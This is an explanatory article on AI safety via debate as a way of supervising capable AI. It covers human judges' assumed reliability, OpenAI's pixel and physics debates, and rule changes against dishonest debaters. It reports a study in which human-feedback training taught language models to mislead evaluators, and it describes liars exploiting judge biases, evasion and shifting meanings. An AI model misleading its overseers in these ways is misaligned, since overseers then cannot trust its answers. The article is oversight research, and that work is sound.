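# Human judges in AI safety via debate, from assumption to experiment

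## What the 2018 debate proposal assumed about its human judge

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who oversee them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The judge is normally a person, although some experiments use a language model instead. Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

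Debaters earn their reward by convincing the judge, and the game gives them no other signal of what is true. If a false argument reliably persuades the judge, training will produce systems that make false arguments. Researchers therefore measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy.

### Why human approval is not enough

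Developers mostly make language models helpful through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards highly rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues order tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In harder tasks, the behaviour is too complicated to follow, or the answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice, so a high rating shows only that the output looked right.

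Later measurements fit this worry. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared models before and after training on human feedback, measuring how often human evaluators approved of the output and how often it was correct. Approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3% in programming, while correctness barely changed. After training, evaluators on the question-answering task marked more wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. Training on a better reward signal improved correctness and led the models to mislead people far less often, which suggests that flaws in the original reward caused the problem.

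The problem is still unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls positive feedback from people "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour" and says that methods that use AI to help people evaluate complex work have so far had limited reliability. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a similar concern about safety research written by AI systems, where human reviewers may miss errors unlike those humans make.

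### How a debate runs

Irving and colleagues' remedy is to add a second AI system with an incentive to find the flaw. The two systems debate in a zero-sum game. Both see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.

The system trains through self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. It debates copies of itself, and each verdict reinforces the winning side's behaviour. To save human time, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer users directly, without a debate for them to watch. Weaknesses in the human judgement used for training can carry over into the finished system.

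The original proposal does not require either debater to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually instead assign the correct answer to one side (the honest debater) and an incorrect answer to the other (the dishonest debater) to see whether the honest debater wins.

Irving and Amanda Askell, who called for experiments on human judges in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), give a small example. An AI assistant is helping someone decide where to go on holiday. One debater, Red, proposes Alaska, and the other, Blue, proposes Bali. Red objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Blue replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Red has no answer, so Bali wins.

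The judge here may have changed their mind twice, first after hearing about the passport and then about the faster service. They never had to consider flight costs or jet lag. Red could instead have objected that Bali is too hot, and Blue would have replied that this traveller prefers too hot to too cold. Red could then have said that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Blue would have pointed out that it is January. A debate follows one such path through a large tree of possible arguments. If Red is good at choosing its best path and still loses, the judge has some evidence that the other paths would have failed too. That evidence is weaker if the debaters are bad at predicting which arguments will win.

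### The complexity analogy

The argument that a weak judge could supervise a much stronger system comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory they demand. P contains problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions the search for a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. Known methods can take exponentially long to find such a route, but anyone can check one by following it.

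Ordinary human feedback resembles the complexity class NP, because the AI proposes something and a person checks it. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm H that reads a question q and some statements and returns yes or no. With a single AI system, the answer is yes if there exists a statement x for which H(q, x) is yes. With an opponent, x must also survive every possible reply y, so the answer is yes if there exists an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) is yes. Each further exchange adds another "there exists" and "for all" to the condition. If the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns.

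Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can let a judge check a total without doing the full count. Suppose one debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below roughly a trillion, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. The judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again picks a false part, and after about forty halvings they are arguing over a single number, which the judge tests to see whether it is prime. If Alice is truthful, she cannot lose, because Bob never has a false count to point to.

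The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a quick judge such that perfect play in a long enough debate gives the right answer. This judge is a procedure chosen to fit the problem, and it applies its rule correctly every time. A human judge comes with existing beliefs and habits, gets tired, and sometimes misreads. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their theory treats judges as "limited but free of error" and gives debaters unlimited computing power, and they present the argument as an analogy. The theorem makes it plausible that a reliable judge with little time could supervise very strong systems, but it gives no reason to think that people are reliable judges.

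### Four assumptions about people

Putting a person in the place of H requires at least the following.

1. A person can correctly settle the narrow claim on which a debate ends. Irving and colleagues state this openly: the exchange continues until it reaches something the human can judge correctly. Their stopping rule is looser, however. A debate ends when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind, and that could equally happen with a judge who is stubbornly wrong. They also raise doubts of their own. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, narrowed down to one inference in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied, and ask whether people can check logic that contains words they do not understand. A long debate may defeat a judge even if each step is easy, because the judge can keep only a few statements in view at once.

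2. Judges' errors do not systematically favour the liar. This assumption stays implicit, since the theorem leaves no room for judge errors of any kind. Random slips matter less, because training on many verdicts can average them out. A predictable mistake gives a debater something to aim for. Irving and colleagues come at the problem through belief bias, people's tendency to assess an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the opponent may have no reply that works. They list possible remedies, among them majority votes, better instructions, practice, and giving more weight to people who judge well, and they expect skilled debaters to try to influence the bias too, for better or worse.

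3. An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument and show it to the judge. Half of this is the paper's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say is an empirical matter in any particular setting. The other half, finding the flaw at all, comes free in the theory because the debaters have unlimited computing power. Outside the theory they see trouble if one debater is much stronger than the other, and they rely on self-play between copies to keep the sides even. They also describe a case that equal strength does not fix. In a simulation with random noise, a liar could choose the noise so that each step looks plausible and the final result is wildly improbable. They doubt that an opponent could always point to something visibly wrong.

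4. More skilled debaters make the judge more accurate, not less. Irving and colleagues never state this as a separate assumption. They hope that perfect play is honest, but real training reaches only approximately perfect play, and they concede that their hope for debaters in that range is "far from a solid argument". They also take up the obvious objection that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous. Their reply is that rewarding both sides for honesty would let them collude on a consistent lie, and that ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a system to fool whatever rewards it. This is a fair defence of debate against its rivals, but it leaves open whether better debaters would help a human judge.

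Irving and Askell later described debate as an amplifier. A judge who gives up a bias once someone points it out should do better with debate than without it, but a judge who gladly accepts whatever confirms the bias could do worse, and the best strategy against such a judge might be quite malicious. They guessed that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, but said this was just intuition.

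Two other proposals from 2018 rely on people in much the same way. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei describe in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, passes them to copies of the AI and combines the answers. In their experiments, though, a hand-coded algorithm did the person's job. Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling, in which earlier AI systems help a person evaluate the next one. They leave open whether mistakes grow from one system to the next.

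### What had been tried

In 2018, no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, let alone out-think its judge. Irving and colleagues therefore gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of ability, by showing them a picture that the judge could not see. Most later experiments kept this setup, called an information gap, but usually replaced the picture with a text.

The main experiment in "AI safety via debate" used an image classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier was trained to recognise handwritten digits from either six or four randomly chosen pixels. Two debaters who saw the whole digit then took turns choosing pixels to reveal to it, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one. They could not fake the pixels. Both debaters were search programs that explored 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so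 the experiment tested strong play against a fixed judge, without self-play training. In one version, both debaters had to name their digit in advance. In the other, the lying debater won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

| Pixels shown | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Debate, lie not fixed in advance | Debate, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

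Debate helped this judge a good deal, and much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit. When the judge was given random pixels, its mistakes were scattered across the digits, but the successful lies in debate clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not show a black pixel where an 8 would have ink. Whatever the cause, a strong liar concentrated on the cases where this judge was easiest to fool. This is the danger in assumption 2, and it arose even without language or human prejudice.

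OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018), which introduced the paper to a wider public, invited readers to try a game on a website. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters may say anything and draw rectangles to show where things are. Each may also reveal one pixel, which is the only evidence the judge can trust. In the post's example, the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar answers that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, which narrows the dispute until a single pixel can settle it.

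In informal play the honest debater usually won, and Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once players knew the game. They left formal experiments for later, and the informal games had no baseline for comparison, such as judging without any arguments or hearing from just one adviser. The honest players' success may also not carry over to AI debaters, because inventing a consistent false picture quickly is hard for a person but might not be for an AI. OpenAI usually had to limit how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a fair chance. Irving and Askell note that a judge can spoil the game by asking each player to spend 15 seconds naming details, since true details are easier to produce than invented ones. The games were therefore better evidence about human liars than about human judges, and OpenAI's own post included the possibility that people "might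 simply be poor judges", even once a debate has reached the simplest facts in dispute.

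## The 2019 call to test human judges by experiment

The assumptions behind debate are largely claims about people, so experiments on people can test them. Irving and Askell, then both at OpenAI, argued this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Distill, February 2019). People do not always give reliable answers about what they value, so the difficulties in training AI on those answers are not only technical. Nobody knew how a method like debate would work with real judges and realistic questions.

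Irving and Askell proposed starting before AI systems could debate, with two people arguing in their place and a third judging. The experiment would involve no machine learning. It resembles the Wizard of Oz technique from research on how people use computers, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine. In the debate experiment, however, participants would know that people were standing in for the AI systems.

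"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" gave several reasons for starting experiments with people right away. Much AI safety research used video games and simulated robots, but problems involving people might appear only when they discuss questions of value in ordinary language. If early experiments showed that debate failed with human debaters, researchers would have more time to try another method or to press for policies that slow dangerous development. Findings about judges should also outlast any particular training method, because the judges would still be human.

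The possible scale of the work was another reason to start early. Irving and Askell could not rule out needing thousands to tens of thousands of people for up to tens of millions of short interactions, and someone would have to train those people and check their work. OpenAI was poorly prepared for this. In a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving said that nobody on the project had run human experiments of this kind.

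### The threshold idea

Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, which experiments could look for. Askell had explained the idea in a 2018 talk in London at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. She called it the "positive amplification threshold" and described it in terms of both rationality and goodness.

In her account, the effect compounds during training. A judge who corrects a bias that a debater has pointed out gives the AI a better verdict to learn from than the judge would have given alone. But if judges reward appeals to their worst instincts, the AI learns to make more of these appeals, and the verdicts get worse.

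*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives two ways the threshold idea could fail. There may be no sharp threshold, only a wide middle range of ability. Or the threshold may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If it does vary, a good result on physics would be weak evidence about ethics. Irving and Askell also did not know whether people in general are above the threshold. An experiment can still test the idea, which predicts that debate should help strong judges and harm weak ones, compared with judging unaided.

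Irving and Askell hoped to find people above the threshold because of research on forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found that some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" kept their lead over several years. Their skill came from identifiable habits of thought, improved with practice and grew further when they worked in teams. A short training in probability also helped ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still present a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped a similar programme could find, train or assemble "superjudges".

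The comparison is limited because a forecaster eventually learns what happened, whereas debate is for questions that have no other source of truth. Irving and Askell proposed beginning with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not. They do not discuss another difference, which is that a debater in training adapts to the judge's weaknesses, while world events do not adapt to a forecaster's. Someone who is excellent at weighing evidence that nobody has arranged to mislead them could therefore still be a poor judge of debate.

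### Why the winning strategy matters

Irving and Askell wanted experiments to answer the question "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" They included "winning" because an experiment with randomly chosen debaters could be misleading. Honest debaters might win only because the liars were beginners, and more practised debaters might find a lie that works.

Judge accuracy is only indirect evidence about the best debating strategy. If judges are right in 90% of debates, that figure measures their accuracy with those particular debaters. Self-play training rewards whatever wins, so it could produce a successful lie that no human debater tried.

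Experimenters can reduce this problem by letting debaters practise against each other and keeping the ones who win most, but they can never be sure that no better strategy exists. This also adds work, because they must train good debaters before they can measure the judges, and they may have to start again for a new task. The result is especially misleading if only the liars are weak, either because they lack practice or because they dislike lying. An honest debater's win is then weak evidence of what would happen against an AI that lies fluently.

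### Choosing a task

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for a good experimental task. The table gives each criterion alongside the paper's assessment of the game in which two debaters argue over a hidden photograph and can reveal single pixels.

| Criterion | Reason | Does the pixel game meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters know the true answer | They need it to score the judge | Yes |
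| The false answer is plausible | If the truth is obvious, honesty wins whatever the judge's ability | Yes, because one or two pixels tell the judge little |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Otherwise direct questions are enough | Yes, because only they see the photograph |
| A complete proof is too long for the debate | Otherwise one debater can simply write it out | Yes, because a full argument would cover a huge number of pixels |
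| The judge can check some facts | Otherwise the judge has only the debaters' word | Yes, the revealed pixels |
| Liars have no "tells", such as tone of voice or hesitation | An AI may not have them | No, because the judge can easily force them |
| Questions, judges and debaters are plentiful | Researchers want to compare many versions of debate | Questions are, because any photograph will do |
| The task involves a known bias (optional) | It shows whether debate reduces bias or increases it | No |
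| The task is realistic (ideally) | Debate is for real questions in science or ethics | No |

To show why the judge needs something to check, Irving and Askell imagine a coin toss that the debaters see and the judge does not. If one debater says heads and the other says tails, arguing can't help the judge tell who is right.

Several criteria for the experiment conflict. The question must be easy enough for the experimenters to know the answer and hard enough for a false answer to sound reasonable. Expert debaters know much more than the judge, but they are scarce, so the experiment may be too small. Askell adds that the judge's task gets harder as the debaters' advantage in knowledge grows. Experts may also be bad at lying, since most fields outside law, politics and philosophy give little practice in building a false but consistent story. Questions about ethical bias are important for AI,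 but people often disagree about the right answers.

Irving and Askell suggest starting with artificial tasks and moving towards realistic ones, using many different experiments to cover the gaps. They accept that this would take longer and could miss problems that arise only when several difficulties occur together.

They also look for tasks in existing research. In one field experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving some applicants white-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. Otherwise identical résumés drew significantly different response rates. In a debate version, one debater could warn the judge about the name. The test doesn't require knowing whether an applicant deserves the job, only that the name should not affect the decision. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving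 said that debate would fail this test if a debater won by subtly using the name to make the judge afraid. Unlike the employers in the original experiment, the judges would know they were being studied.

Choices between gambles looked like another promising source, because psychologists have already catalogued the mistakes people make with them. But when the gambles are simple, one debater may be able to settle the question with a short calculation. The liar then has nothing useful to say, and the experiment reveals little about debate.

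### Seven questions about judges

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to answer seven questions, most of which apply to any method that learns from human judgement.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" first asks how well people judge debates without being selected or trained. If a person picked at random is easily taken in by bad reasoning, the AI will learn to use it. Even if the judge is picked at random, the debaters will adapt to that judge in training.

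If people differ in ability, researchers may be able to identify good judges by comparing each person's verdicts with those of other judges, of experts, or of people who had more time. Ideally, the selection test would work without knowing the right answers, although researchers would need those answers to check the test. Irving and Askell warn that good tests may not exist, and that any test could bias the choice of judges. Expertise in the subject is not a safe guide either, as they cite evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

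Debate depends most on the third question, whether judging skill transfers from one subject to another. Researchers can measure a judge only on questions with known answers, but they want to rely on that judge for questions whose answers nobody knows. Knowledge often fails to transfer between fields. Irving and Askell hope the ability to assess an argument transfers better, but they offer this only as a possibility.

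They then ask whether training makes people better judges. The methods they consider include practice, peer review, tournaments and argument mapping (diagramming how the claims in an argument support one another).

Two more questions are whether people judge some kinds of question better than others, and whether some debate formats are easier to judge. Simple rewording may help with the first. For example, stating a probability as a frequency, such as 3 in 100, can reduce some known errors. On format, Irving and Askell note that people might, surprisingly, judge better when a debate stirs strong emotions, though a rule requiring calm, factual statements seems sensible.

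Finally, they ask whether groups judge better than individuals. A majority vote is the simplest method, but it can amplify bad judgement as well as good. Judges could instead discuss a debate, review each other's reasoning or follow a structured procedure such as the Delphi technique, which teams of forecasters already use.

These questions are more practical than most in social science. Psychologists usually want to know how people behave in ordinary life, so it is a problem if the laboratory changes their behaviour. But the designers of a debate system can train judges, drop the bad ones and change the rules. When an audience member at Askell's talk raised the danger of internet trolls, she replied that a vetted group of trained judges would give the verdicts, not the general public. She was assuming that selection and training work, which the experiments were supposed to test.

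### The informal trials

OpenAI had already made a few attempts of its own. The honest side usually won the pixel game, but Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version without help from people trained in experimental design.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes expert debate as more interesting. In these debates, two people who know a subject argue in front of a judge who does not, and one of them lies. The paper's first such debate was about whether the complexity class P is probably the same as BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly if it may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. The debaters could point to a small piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question directly.

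The debaters wrote a full transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several other laypeople, so that tone of voice and hesitation wouldn't give the liar away. Even the layperson in the room chose the liar, having misunderstood the question, and Irving, the honest debater, never noticed the misunderstanding. He told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had "perfectly understandably" misread how he framed the question early on. After that, his side seemed to have the harder case to make.

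The original theory did not allow for this kind of failure. The judge may have reasoned perfectly well, but about the wrong question. The liar seems to have needed no special skill, because the judge's misunderstanding was enough. The precaution against tells had made matters worse, because a judge who says little gives the honest debater no chance to notice a misunderstanding.

For the second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge comment and ask questions throughout. The subject was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Red, the liar, claimed a circuit with N inputs needs only about N² steps. Blue said the number of steps very probably grows exponentially with N. Nobody has proved the answer, but both debaters privately believed Blue's was right. Each could truthfully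 quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and anything else they said could be a lie.

Red credited the result to Shor's algorithm, a real quantum method for a different problem, factoring numbers, and described an invented procedure under that name. When the judge doubted this, Red answered that everyday intuitions fail in quantum physics. The judge told Red that this seemed weaker than what someone with a compelling argument would offer. Later, Red said that a calculation proved the point, and Blue had not worked through the calculation. The judge admitted that much of the debate was "over my head" and asked them for a simple claim that could settle the dispute.

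Blue eventually found one. In quantum mechanics every state has an amplitude, and the square of its size gives the state's probability. Red had described a step that subtracts an amount from one amplitude and adds it to another. Blue quoted Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and showed that Red's step breaks this rule. For example, amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6 are allowed because their squares, 0.64 and 0.36, add up to 1. Moving 0.1 from the first to the second makes both amplitudes 0.7, and their squares add up to only 0.98. Red replied that a measurement after each step would correct the total. Blue answered that the laws of physics must hold before the measurement too, and the debate reached its limit.

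The judge and the other readers of the transcript all identified the liar. The debate had narrowed from a question the judge could not assess to simple arithmetic, much as it should in theory. But the judge and readers may also have relied on Red's repeated avoidance of writing down the exact operation, which Blue had pointed out. A more fluent liar, human or AI, might not have given them that clue.

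Irving and Askell say that the transcripts are not real data, only an example of what such a debate might look like. Their caution was justified, because there were only a few debates, all among people at OpenAI, and no baseline. Both the question being debated and the rules changed between the two debates, so the better result may have had nothing to do with the judge's questions. Other people who read the transcript could not see facial expressions, but they did see the first judge's questions, which may have steered them. Askell had told her London audience that people seemed to "update in the right direction", but that there was not enough data to be sure.

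A drawback of letting the judge speak is that both debaters learn what the judge is thinking, and a liar can use this to find the judge's weak points. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he did not know how much the debaters should learn about the judge. For experiments he favoured telling them as much as possible, because a method that is safe only while the AI knows little about its judge may not stay safe with a very capable AI.

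### From human stand-ins to advanced AI

The proposal to experiment with people adds an assumption of its own to the four that debate already makes.

5. Results with stand-ins carry over to advanced AI. People can replace the AI debaters, or a gap in knowledge can replace a gap in ability, and what researchers learn about judges still holds when the debaters are far more capable than any person.

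Irving and Askell call this "a hard ask" and say the problem is fundamental, because future AI systems are not available for study. Their main fear is that an experiment will make debate appear to work when it does not. This could happen if the human liars are weak or the task is too easy. They also expect training methods to change by the time debate is needed.

Human experiments leave out one part of the system, the model trained to predict people's verdicts. Irving worried in the interview that judging might be so hard that this model would need human-level ability. Developers would then have to make the model trustworthy before they could use it to make the debaters trustworthy. He hoped that checking whether one statement fits with the next is easier than producing a long argument, but called the problem unresolved.

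Irving and Askell have some reasons for optimism. It may be enough to show that one form of debate is reliably better than another, rather than that it works in absolute terms, and they think such comparisons are more likely to hold for future AI. Narrowing the choice of designs would help even if researchers don't find the single best one, because it would leave less to test once capable AI arrives. A failure would also be informative, because if AI becomes harder to supervise as it grows more capable, a method that already fails with human debaters is unlikely to do better later.

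The argument from comparisons is weaker than it looks, because AI debaters will probably have different strengths from people, and the best format for one may not suit the other. Making both sides name details at speed would work very well in a test of human debaters but might do nothing against an AI. Failures with human debaters can also mislead. The debate about P and BPP went wrong because Irving did not realise what his judge was thinking, and a more perceptive debater might have. Even so, that failure gave OpenAI something specific to fix, which an easy win for the honest side would not have done.

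Irving and Askell's last safeguard is to leave some questions unanswered. If people turn out to be poor judges of a subject, developers can train the AI to admit that it does not know. This helps only where delay is safe. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he believes humanity can safely be slow to make its largest ethical decisions, and called this "a very strong assumption about the world".

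### How people received the call

When OpenAI announced *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, it said it planned to hire social scientists to work on these questions full time. Several OpenAI researchers had already helped organise a workshop at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, led by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Margaret Levi and Federica Carugati, and the group continued to meet. Askell, a philosopher by training, was working on how to identify and train good judges of debate, according to a biography from the Future of Life Institute (2019). OpenAI later ran more debates, and the research organisation Ought was already studying how teams of people break questions into parts.

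The call also reached AI safety researchers more widely through the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of research in the field, which placed the paper among its highlights. The paper's title became something of a slogan, and a few years later a computational cognitive scientist who had looked for such work complained that people were reading it too broadly. The scientist thought the paper described a narrow kind of job, for researchers who can run quantitative experiments on people, write software and work closely with machine learning teams, and guessed that there were at most two such openings a year. Others replied that AI policy had plenty of use for economists, sociologists and legal scholars.

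Irving and Askell had partly encouraged the broad reading by naming economics, political science and law among the relevant fields. In her talk, Askell had asked more specifically for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists and behavioural economists who might want to scale up the experiments and run them.

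## Human debates at OpenAI and Ought, 2019 to 2020

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran debates between people in the second half of 2019, as part of an OpenAI team called Reflection-Humans. *Writeup* (2020) describes the work and compares overseeing an AI to hiring an expert. If a layperson pays a physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has little reason to do careful work or even to be right. Rules that get honest answers out of the physicist might also work for training an AI that knows more physics than its overseers.

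### From crowdworkers to a 90% standard

The team first planned a fairly conventional experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. Many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, would then read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. In the easier one, judges would answer the question before reading anything. In the harder one, they would first read a single explanation arguing for either the correct or the incorrect answer. The harder baseline resembles consultancy, a setup used in later experiments, where the judge can also question the one expert.

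The team worried that Mechanical Turk workers, who try to finish tasks as fast as possible, would give poor data even after screening. It also suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters. So it brought in better judges and let them ask questions, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

In theory, the honest debater wins by steering the debate towards the flaw in the other side's argument, but in practice the dishonest debater often evaded this. These failures led Barnes and colleagues to adopt an absolute target, because a modest improvement over a baseline would not have shown that honesty had the systematic advantage the theory predicts. They wanted judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They also wanted everyone involved to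 feel that dishonest answers are fundamentally at a disadvantage.

The researchers stopped relying on outside judges and debaters and tested most changes among themselves, with help from contractors. They ran debates, identified a failure, described it as precisely as they could, changed the rules and tried again. If a set of rules held up, they would try harder to break it, with more difficult questions and perhaps a bounty. They wanted to end up with either rules that held up against the most devious dishonest debaters or a clear problem that showed why debate cannot work for some class of questions.

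This was much faster than collecting hundreds of judgments for each version of the rules. The team could also see why a debate had failed, which an accuracy figure would not have shown. But Barnes and colleagues report neither the number of debates nor an accuracy rate, so readers cannot tell how close the rules came to 90%. The people who designed the rules also played under them, and in one physics debate Barnes argued both sides herself. Without a baseline, even a 90% success rate would not have shown how much the debate added to what the judges could work out alone. Researchers later disagreed about whether such a high absolute standard was the right test.

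### Choosing physics puzzles

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in quotations. They preferred physics partly because the judge has to cope with unfamiliar concepts. The judge can read a whole physics question and still not understand it, which is closer to the position of someone supervising a more capable AI than the text task, where the judge lacks facts.

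The team wanted questions that attentive judges often get wrong, that debaters reliably get right, and that no single argument could settle. Such questions were hard to find. One candidate was about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the coiled spring toys. Videos clearly show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why, so the honest side could only appeal to the video. Other puzzles failed when someone wrote the dishonest case and found that the question was underspecified and the "wrong" answer was quite reasonable.

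### Evasion, and arguing about one claim at a time

In free-text debates, dishonest debaters often avoided the question. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen with uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked for a definition, and added a new question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had dealt with. Many debates turned into each debater repeating the best part of their own case.

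Barnes discussed these debates in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. She thought careful reading would not solve the problem. A layperson might follow every word of an argument between two physicists, each accusing the other of a mistake, and still not know which accusation to pursue. The debaters do know, so she thought the rules should use their knowledge.

The team's remedy was to make the debate recursive, with each round covering a smaller part of the dispute. Each debater supports their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other's argument. The opponent can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

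Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with a short prime-counting debate, much like the one between Alice and Bob. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The next round is about the claim that five of them are no greater than 10 (there are four), and the last is about whether two primes are "between 5 and 10". The judge settles only this last claim and reads the earlier rounds just for context.

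At first the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, as a cautious assumption. *Debate update* (2020), by Barnes and Christiano, describes a later rule under which debaters give up a small part of their score to make that choice. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, reach the flaw and recover the points by winning, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument finds no flaw and only loses points. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could prolong the debate indefinitely by returning to the same question. Barnes told Filan that a method is as useless if a liar can force endless draws as it is if the liar wins.

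### Misleading framing and symmetrical turns

Dishonest debaters also did well by deciding how to approach the problem. They would break it down in the wrong way, then make statements that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. If the dishonest case was compelling, the honest debater could end up attacking it without presenting their own, and debates seemed to go worse when this happened. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, warned of a related imbalance between attack and defence, which is well known in American competitive policy debate. The team also worried about the advantage of speaking first or last.

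The revised format makes the turns symmetrical. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, and each must make a positive case and can attack the other's. A liar can therefore no longer frame the debate before the honest debater has spoken. The judge may still find the misleading approach more natural, even with symmetrical turns.

Recursion also made one kind of misleading argument harder to answer. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, but an argument can give a false overall impression even when every claim in it is true. Barnes and Christiano report a further change to deal with this. Each round now also included the question of which of the two answers its claims better supported, and the honest debater could move the debate to that question.

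### Ambiguity and the iceberg

Arguing about small pieces made ambiguity worse. In the prime-number example, "between 5 and 10" may or may not include 5. If it does, the range contains two primes, 5 and 7, but the debater's total counts 5 twice. If it doesn't, the range contains only one prime, 7. A dishonest debater can use whichever meaning suits the part of the argument under attack.

The team ran into this in a puzzle about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. But a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, and losing the air hardly changes the iceberg's weight, so the water level should stay the same.

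Some invented numbers show how the argument misleads. Suppose the ice weighs 9 kilograms, so the iceberg displaces 9 litres of water. At first, 7 litres of ice and 2 litres of trapped air lie below the waterline. When the air escapes, the ice sinks until 9 litres of ice are below the waterline. The first step of the dishonest argument is that the iceberg's displacement increases, and the second is that this increase makes the water spill over. Whether each step is true depends on what "displacement" means.

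| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Step 1: does it increase? | Step 2: would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice only | Yes, from 7 to 9 litres | No, because the ice only takes the place of the air |
| Ice and air together | No, it stays at 9 litres | Yes |

Neither meaning makes both steps true. But the dishonest debater claims to have meant only the ice if the honest debater challenges step 1, and the whole iceberg if the honest debater challenges step 2. Either defence sounds fine to a judge who concentrates on the last round. This resembles the "motte and bailey" fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged.

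The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but has little room to do so, and the judge must compare what the opponent meant in two different rounds. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations didn't reliably work. The judge also can't rule against anyone who is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too. Displacement is a fairly easy concept, and the team expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

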